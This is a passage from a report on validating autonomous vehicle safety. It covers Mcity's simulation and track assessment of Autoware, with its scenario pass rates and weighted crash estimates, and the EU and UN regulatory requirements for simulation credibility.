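Confirming simulation results in mixed reality reduces the bias less than confirming them on a track with dummies. If the same software draws the pedestrian in both simulation and mixed reality, the same mistake can appear in both. Public roads don't have this problem, but dangerous combinations of clothing, light and timing are rare there.

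### Mcity's two-part assessment

Searching for failures does not show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore combined two kinds of test at Mcity. The Driver Licensing Test uses controlled scenarios, and the Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous traffic. They applied both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

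The licensing test used 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions considered. Cases were graded by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do, and trivial and impossible cases were left out. Each case was run three times, and the car failed a scenario if it collided in any run of any case.

In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. These four results show how uneven its performance was:

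| Scenario | Cases passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following | 40 of 40 | Pass |
| Pedestrian or cyclist on a marked crossing | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing elsewhere | 7 of 33 | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 0 of 51 | Fail |

Across all the scenarios, Autoware passed 499 of 723 cases, or 69%. Under the strict rule, it passed 6 of 14, or 43%, so the two figures should be reported together. Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so detection errors did not cause the crossing failures. In one case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². Real perception could have added failures.

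For the traffic test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity among vehicles that sometimes made human mistakes. The simulator made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent than in normal traffic, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this, much as the Virginia Tech team does:

*crash probability per lap ≈ (1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).*

Here *crashᵢ* is 1 if lap *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, *P* is the probability of that lap's events in normal traffic, and *q* is their probability in the test. If the simulator raises the chance of a manoeuvre from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 10, a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash.

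The result was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed at almost exactly the recorded rate, but this is weak evidence of realism because the researchers had used the same records to set how often those drivers made mistakes. The researchers excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck, so the result doesn't account for those failures.

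Both headline results come entirely from simulation. The track tests were demonstrations:

- For the licensing test, a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software met a soft car turning across its path and a child dummy crossing away from a marked crossing. It passed all ten cases, five of each kind.
- For the traffic test, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove laps among virtual vehicles. Its perception software was again switched off, which makes the set-up closer to ViL than to mixed reality in the terms used here.

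The Lincoln had several kinds of crash resembling those in simulation, but Liu and colleagues do not give its crash rate. The Tesla had no simulated counterpart. Even if its ten cases were a random sample, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The assessment's design is useful for combining controlled tests with traffic, but it does not measure how well the simulated results transfer to the track.

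### What regulators require

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers can add simulated results to the required track and road tests if they demonstrate that their simulation tools are credible. The regulation names five properties for this:

- capability: what the tools can simulate and what risks come with using them
- accuracy: how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness: how sound their data and algorithms are
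- usability: what training the users need and how well the manufacturer manages the tools
- fitness for purpose: how suitable the tools are for the driving system and its operating conditions.

The proof includes comparisons with physical tests and a description of the remaining uncertainty. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an interpretation of the regulation to help manufacturers and authorities apply it. Credibility has to be specific to the conditions of use, as Reway's contrast between daytime and bad-weather tests illustrates.

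The United Nations' "multi-pillar" method combines simulation, track tests and real-world driving with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Under these rules, manufacturers must have a system for managing safety and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

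Under UN Regulation No. 185, one of two forms of the UN rules for automated driving, authorities approve cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other form, a parallel global technical regulation, suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules require credible methods for track and road tests as well as simulation, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

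Mixed reality does not have its own pillar. It makes sense to ask for the same proof of credibility for its simulated objects as for a full simulation, and for that proof to cover the delay and position errors that arise when a real car interacts with them.

The requirement to use several modes does not specify how to divide the tests among them. Skoglund and colleagues, in their docking demonstration, criticise the UN method for offering little practical guidance on this or on what counts as an acceptable result. A manufacturer could therefore use every mode but run track tests only on the failures its simulator had predicted. An assessor can guard against this by choosing some track tests independently, including cases the car passed in simulation.
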